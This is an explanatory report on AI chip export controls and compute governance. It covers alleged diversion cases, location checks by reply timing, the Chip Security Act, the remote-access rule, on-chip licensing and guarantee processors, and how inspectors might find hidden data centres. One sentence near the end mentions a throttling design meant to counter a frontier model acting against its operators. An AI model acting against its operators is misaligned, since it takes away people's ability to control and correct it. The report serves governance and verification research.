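Two cases account for nearly 90% of the diverted chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged people who worked for Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025.

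Epoch AI estimates that if every server reached China, the country received about 141,000 H100-equivalents, as much as fourteen of the 10,000-chip clusters in the earlier examples. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A visit to its premises could have raised suspicion. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company, but the public learned of the allegations only long afterwards.

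Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips cannot come from measurement error, as a shortfall in a nuclear plant's accounts can. But the missing chips could be in storage or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

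On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department charged three technology executives over a scheme involving Megaspeed (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). One heads a Chinese electronics company, which CBS News does not name in *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). These cases have not been proved in court.

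Inspections are useful only if inspectors can trust what they see. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers with advance notice of inspections had shown inspectors other servers in place of the ones already in China.

### Huawei's orders from TSMC

The largest known failure of export controls may have come through orders placed with the chipmaker TSMC, rather than through smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei has been under American restrictions since 2019, and TSMC stopped making advanced chips for it in 2020. In October 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon made by TSMC inside. TSMC had been filling orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo, for a chip whose design matched Huawei's. TSMC stopped the shipments to Sophgo and alerted the US government.

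Allen reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million of these pieces. Each of Huawei's better processors uses two of them and has about 80% of an H100's processing power on paper. Two million pieces could therefore provide the processing power of up to 800,000 H100s, before any losses from defects or memory shortages. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggled chips.

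TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to an April 2025 Reuters story that CNAS cites. Under a January 2025 BIS rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip is subject to the strictest controls unless an approved designer ordered it or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. Leaks from factories should be easier to stop than smuggling, because only a few factories can make such chips and the companies that run them know what they are making.

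### Checking a chip's location by timing

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have instead proposed timing how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted server nearby, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

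The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the chip did not prepare its answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the time between question and reply sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

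Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip 4 milliseconds after contacting it. Even at the speed of light, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, or anywhere else in China, because a reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably within 400 km, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight.

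A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,750 km away, a range that includes southern China, or it could be in the next building on a congested network. The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because a reply can always be delayed but can't travel faster than light. There is reason to inspect a chip that keeps replying slowly or stops replying.

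The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so even a reply within 1 millisecond would barely rule out a site in China. Several servers in different places can narrow the area but cannot identify the building. The test also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could have a different machine answer from the right place.

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip was at that moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so a developer could carry out forbidden training on chips that pass every check. In the treaty designs described earlier, location verification would help maintain a register of chips, but inspectors would need other methods to learn what the chips were doing.

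Chip tracking would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, thinks the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million, Transformer reports. Tracking would also require 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The upper figure is half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s with ordinary cloud servers.

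### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a similar bill followed in the House. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve an amended version, which would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements and location signals as methods the bill would accept. The Commerce Department would choose, and one method would be enough, so the bill would not necessarily require a tracking device. If the department chose company statements, the law would add little to the promises that buyers already make. The committee's version rules out kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

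The committee's version of the bill gave the government more time than the original did, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post that quotes the bill.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
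| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Government requires stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the law passes, or never. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not say they must be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could prepare. The government could still make surprise visits under this wording, so how well the audits work depends heavily on the rules it writes.

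The duty would not cover most chips already abroad, because it applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries. The hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in China would remain hidden capacity, meaning unmonitored chips whose location inspectors do not know.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, his account is consistent with the demonstration on H100s and with a tool Nvidia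 announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

Industry's better argument is that foreign customers may not trust American chips that report their location, and some might turn to Huawei. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. Verifying a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither and does not expose the customer's data. That may not persuade a worried customer, though Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply.

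The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

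All three are in the text that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The Senate would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it, so tracking was not yet law on 9 December.

The other two measures are the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would require officials to refuse every licence to sell Chinese companies chips above a set performance level. The government could not change that level for 18 months, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out for at least that long. Busan Ilbo adds that Congress would see licences for weaker chips at least 15 days before approval. The bill would also write into law the limit keeping shipments to China below half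 of American supply.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer can train a model by renting chips in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies barred from buying a chip could therefore still rent it legally. The smuggling estimates do not include any of this use.

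A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It is meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and the limit also applies if the owner starts serving such customers later.

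12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100s, which are rated at about 16,000 TPP each. Running at 40% of full speed, these chips would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre without a licence. However, the same chips would take only 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training.

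Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says the government's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements are contestable, so companies may challenge them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The licence requirement gives officials a chance to stop suspicious sales in Southeast Asia, where Supermicro's alleged customer and Megaspeed operated.

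Enforcement still depends on data-centre owners knowing who their customers really are. But an owner can cut off access to a rented chip in seconds, while a chip shipped to China is very hard to get back. The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to keep a licensing rule for remote access, so a later administration could not simply drop it.

### Whom the controls bind

Export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy or rent, but they put almost no limit on American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can buy as many chips in the United States as they can afford and train whatever they like. The January 2026 rule even protects their place in the queue for chips. In the racing game described earlier, the controls slow only one player. That may lengthen the American lead, but it gives neither government a reason to hold back.

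To support a common rule, the controls would first have to cover chips inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports and over later transfers abroad. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is neither, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

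Licences would also have to depend on what a developer does, whereas at present they depend largely on where its parent company is headquartered. Under a common rule, a Chinese company that accepted inspections and training limits could buy chips, and an American company that refused them could not. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply a similar test to countries.

A government offered chips in return for accepting inspections would need to believe that the offer would last, and it could reasonably wonder what would happen after the next American election. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, then lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the stronger H200, and Congress may now tighten the conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan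 for worldwide chip licences, lasted four months before the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

Someone would also have to know where all the chips are. The March version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported AI chip, but does not require it to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. For that purpose, it would also have to include chips in the United States and chips made in China. Both governments would need a way to check it, because China is unlikely to trust a record that only the US government can see.

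Smuggled chips would be the hardest to add to a common register. American investigators can search for them only from outside China, and their owners have strong reason to hide them from the US government. The owners have less reason to hide them from the Chinese government, because selling these chips is legal in China. If the Chinese government wanted the register to work, it could order owners to declare their chips, and it would probably find far more of them than any American tracking system could.

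## Could a chip enforce the rules itself?

An export licence has little force once a chip has arrived. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around a chip that reports on, proves or limits how the chip is used, and it would keep working after delivery. In principle, it could stop a forbidden training run partway through without a court order or an on-site inspector. Most of these mechanisms are still only designs, and the strongest would give a great deal of power to whoever controls them.

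### Counters, licences and limits on linking

The simplest mechanism is a counter. According to Ansari, H100s already count the operations they perform and measure memory use, network traffic and power. A regulator could set a maximum. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs its basic functions. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

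A licence limits how much a chip can be used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on their processors. In a RAND proposal that Ansari reviews, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed.

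A third approach limits how chips connect. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second between a chip and any chip outside its authorised group. Chips in a small group could then work together at full speed, but the group could not join a large cluster. Ansari found no published analysis of how low the limit would have to be to prevent frontier training without hampering scientific computing. Newer training methods also need less communication between chips.

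### One chip's licence, from issue to expiry

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licensing system simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. For a single H100, it would work like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and perhaps its location and purpose. Email is enough, so the chip itself does not need an internet connection.
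2. The regulator issues a small file that contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature when it starts up. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot use one licence twice.
4. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
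5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more work until the owner supplies one.

At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under a week. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples takes about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so each chip would use up four licences and start a fifth. A regulator that learned of a forbidden run could end it within a week by issuing no more licences, unless the owner had saved some up. Petrie suggests regulators could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

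Expiry makes this hard to evade. An owner can block a shutdown signal, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out, but blocking signals does not help if the chip stops by default.

Clock cycles show how long a chip has run but not what it has computed, so a week of weather forecasting uses up a licence as fast as a week of forbidden training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting FLOP instead, with a central authority deciding whether to renew each chip's budget. Even then, one chip's count does not show whether 10,000 chips worked on one model or 10,000 separate ones.

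Petrie's newer design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of separate licence checks across each chip, so that disabling one would leave the others working. Each check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 checks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Unlike the firmware version, this design requires new chips.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

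Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor called the "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can keep signed records of the chip's work. It can also block some of that work if its owners or governments choose.

When a chip passes on a partial result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed record of how much computation went into it. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the next record shows a total of 10²¹. The final record might show only that the model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could check that without seeing the code, the data or the exact total, which would ease the conflict between inspectors' access and developers' trade secrets in the treaty designs.

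Proving that no forbidden run took place is harder. The developer would have to add up the receipts for all its chips' work and compare the total with the most they could have done, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its material. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If 5% of that is unexplained, the gap is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow for a single run. Over two months, the gap would be large enough to hide a run at the limit. The receipts would therefore have to cover nearly everything, including the time when chips sat idle.

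A guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking training above a compute limit, requiring safety tests at set intervals, or keeping a model from running outside approved enclosures. The last rule would stop a developer from publishing the weights. Governments could change the rules through signed updates, and a chip that missed an update for, say, three months would stop working.

The chip could not detect a user's intentions, because a search for flaws in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also build a system from several smaller models, each below the limit, and combine them elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, so they suggest setting the limits with this in mind.

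### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, including ordinary legal and administrative tools as well as changes to chips.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
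| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters, guarantee processors, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Limits on linking built into chips, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

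These are one researcher's judgements based on published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Four of the six mechanisms at the core of treaty verification still require research: counters, guarantee processors, off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The other two, physical inspections and controls on the chipmaking supply chain, are largely usable now. A treaty could therefore start with inspections and add the chip mechanisms later.

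Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about 4 more years. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a similar range in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimating that new chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. Aarne worked on both estimates, so they are not independent.

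Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres companies were planning. That date now seems unachievable for anything built into the chip. In April 2026 Ansari found that neither the guarantee processor nor the system of scattered off-switches had been manufactured or tested against physical attack.

Some parts already exist. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help check other records. Researchers have also used existing security features to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. These records rely on protected areas inside processors that can prove which software they loaded. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's version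 of these protected areas could not yet cover work spread across many servers, which frontier training requires. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this approach as usable now for smaller models but not for frontier ones.

Newer work has moved towards designing circuits. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) notes that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals and offers a design that could slow a chip by degrees. The design is meant to counter a frontier model acting against its operators, not smuggling. The largest practical step so far concerns only location. Nvidia announced on 30 November that non-US cloud companies renting out its data-centre chips must prove where the chips are, as TechPowerUp reports in *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia also plans physical checks at their sites,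 according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Evidence of tampering instead of a tamper-proof chip

A chip's owner has years to tamper with it, and a government can use a specialised laboratory, so no design is likely to resist forever. Ansari argues that it does not have to. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the mechanism should cost more than obeying the rules. A government may be able to defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be slow and expensive, and the protection is meant to make such tampering leave traces. The nuclear agency's seals similarly show that someone has opened a container, though they do not prevent it.

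Inspectors then have to check the chips for tampering. At the usual 40% of full speed, a developer would need 1,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If it had tampered with 1,000 chips in a cluster of 10,000, inspectors who examined 29 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with only 100, they would have to examine about 300 for the same chance, but the same training run would take more than nine months on those 100 chips. These calculations assume that inspectors can choose the chips themselves and can recognise tampering.

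Early supporters of guarantee processors hoped to avoid inspections entirely. The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed chips that would enforce agreed rules without anyone knowing who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions will need occasional inspections, because nobody could justify complete trust in a new device. Inspectors need to know where to go, so the system also needs a register of chips and their owners.

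An enclosure that only reveals tampering does not deter a government that has already expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider such an enclosure enough to prove what a chip has done, but not to guarantee what it will do. The guarantee requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. Companies already sell small security processors with this kind of protection, but Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under the American standard. Engineers would have to adapt the protection to AI chips, which are larger and give off far more heat.

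A weakness added during design or manufacture may be a more serious risk for a rival government. It would affect every chip in the production run, and inspecting the finished enclosures for damage would not reveal it.

### Who holds the keys?

If a chip needs a licence to work at all, whoever issues the licences can shut it down remotely. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the US government is the obvious issuer. A country that bought such chips would have to trust Washington not to shut down its data centres during a dispute. As Ansari notes, the IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants.

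China has raised this fear even about chips whose maker denies that they have an off-switch. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip. The regulator's statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied the chips had any back doors.

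The suspicion also gives China a reason to buy chips elsewhere. In November 2026, Chinese experts argued that American pressure on Nvidia could speed up the move to domestic chips (Global Times, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). An American mechanism would not control those chips.

Nvidia objects on security grounds too. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Reber, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). 3DTested reports that he warned that hackers could exploit any such control, and compared it to the Clipper Chip. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to decrypt messages. Nvidia prefers software features that users control, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

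The objection is strongest against a secret mechanism with a single key. In Petrie's licensing system, a thief who copied the regulator's key could license any chip, which would make the control useless. The stolen key could not switch chips off, but an attack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences would eventually do so.

Supporters reply that the design of the guarantee processor could be published, so that any government's engineers could search it for back doors and then examine randomly chosen chips to confirm that they match. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting processors from three manufacturers and comparing their results. The part that destroys a chip after a break-in would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures could reassure China about the added parts. The design of the Nvidia chip beside them would still be a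 trade secret, but the guarantee processor would control what went in and out of it.

Another reply is to divide the keys among governments, so that a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* of them. Then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block a licence by refusing to sign. With only the United States and China, neither choice of *k* works well. If one signature is enough, each can license its own developers and the system restrains neither. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's chips. With five governments and three required signatures, it takes three to approve a licence and three to block one. Neither the United States nor China could then approve or block a licence alone, but the other governments could outvote either of them. The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' treaty are meant to prevent that.

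Refusing a licence would do less harm if the chip had fallback rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares these to a bill of rights for chip owners. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models that governments had approved as safe, so a refusal would stop frontier training without shutting down a hospital's computers. But governments could not reliably force owners to install corrections to the fallback rules, so a loophole might be permanent.

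Governments could also omit the off-switch and use guarantee processors only to produce records. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new power to coerce each other. The US and China seem most likely to accept this version, though a breach would have no automatic consequence.

### The chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use without these mechanisms. The quickest remedy is Petrie's firmware update. Judging by Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appears to have all the security features Petrie rates as most important for this, since it runs only authenticated firmware and can block a return to older versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version might take six months to develop and that deployment could begin within a year.

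The chip's owner still has to install the firmware update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. That might persuade a cloud company that buys every new generation, but someone who bought smuggled chips has no warranty to lose. Firmware also gives less protection against physical tampering than a purpose-built chip.

Engineers could also retrofit a server by replacing its network card with one that works as a guarantee processor, or by plugging a separate device into a spare slot. Nvidia would not have to make the new part, which could help with trust as well as speed, and Amazon already plans to use its own network cards in Nvidia servers. But a retrofit is easier to separate from the chip it monitors, so it would need its own sealed enclosure, or seals and cameras around the server.

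Governments could instead wait for the old chips to become obsolete. Epoch AI figures cited by Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. But developers could still use obsolete chips to exceed a fixed compute limit. Epoch AI estimates that China had received 660,000 H100-equivalents illegally by the end of 2025. Less than a sixth of them, in one cluster, could reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

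Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country making its own chips could also leave the mechanism out of new ones. Inspectors would therefore have to watch chip factories as well as find the old chips, and any chip they missed would lack the built-in rules.

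## Could inspectors catch a forbidden training run?

Chips without built-in rules will stay in use for years, so inspectors would need other ways to catch a forbidden training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three tasks: keep new chips in monitored data centres, find existing chips elsewhere, and check what the monitored chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on monitored chips and give less attention to finding hidden ones. They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden chips.

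### Keeping track of new chips

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. This is manageable because few companies make AI chips or the parts and machines needed to produce them. If inspectors could not follow a factory's output, governments would halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If the tracking worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

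Several hundred thousand chips have probably reached China despite American export controls, which is some reason to doubt that chips can be tracked. The evidence is weak, though, because those controls never followed each chip to its destination. Getting each government to trust the other's tracking would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The United States would at least need access to Chinese chip factories.

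### Finding hidden chips

Public information already shows who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

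Inspectors can know who owns the chips without knowing which building houses them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million. The catalogue was not meant to be complete, so a government with more staff and better sources could presumably locate many more.

Satellites can find the larger data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers stands out on a building that small. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like that of other commercial buildings, and at 100 nothing visible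 from outside distinguishes the site.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites there were. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the smallest site the program can detect could be well below 10 MW.

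Electricity records provide a separate check, if the power companies cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. Smaller ones would be harder to pick out, because there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW and millions of ordinary American businesses draw a similar amount of power.

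Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

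### What a hidden site could train

The size of a hidden site matters because it determines how long a forbidden run would take. At the usual 40% of full speed, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so:

training time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
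| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Inspectors could enforce a rule at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's plan. A site of 1,000 chips could easily escape notice, but it would need eight years to complete a run that large. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could complete a run every month. Their treaty therefore depends much more on informants, intelligence agencies and tracking new chips. Small hidden sites also become a bigger problem as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

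Several hidden sites could also share a training run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cautiously assumes that training spread across many data centres will lose little efficiency. If so, ten sites of 1,000 chips each could do almost as much work as one site of 10,000, and none of the ten would stand out in a satellite image.

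Inspectors would also have little time. A site of 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Scher and colleagues' treaty gives a government 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, so inspectors would have to suspect the run within its first two days to interrupt it. They could still catch the government afterwards, because the treaty prohibits undeclared clusters of this size regardless of what they have been used to train.

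### Accounting for a declared data centre

At a declared site, inspectors must verify that the developer did the work it reported and that the chips did nothing else. Most schemes for this go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer keeps enough records of its training runs to explain every snapshot, and inspectors check the snapshots against those records. The scheme also has governments track chip sales so that nobody can collect a large number of unmonitored chips.

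Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add ways to do this without relying on the chips themselves. They doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to give evidence against their owners. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting data and software on processors. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to secure, and technicians can add some of them to existing servers. A check on a training run would go roughly like this:

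1. The developer declares the run, including its code and data, and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. Meters record how much power the chips draw, which shows when they were working.
3. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record a sample of what the servers send each other.
4. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random. A secure computer starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each stretch, repeats the training and tests whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.
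5. Inspectors work out how many hours of chip time the confirmed work needed and compare this with the hours that the meters recorded.
6. On-site inspectors look for anything that would make the records misleading, such as an unmetered power cable, a damaged seal or a room missing from the building's plans.

The fifth step uses a simple formula:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (chip's maximum FLOP per hour × share of the maximum achieved)

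Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s at full load for 30 days, using 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty allows. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, that run would use about 700,000 chip-hours. The developer must account for the other 6.5 million, because they would be enough for nine more runs of the same size.

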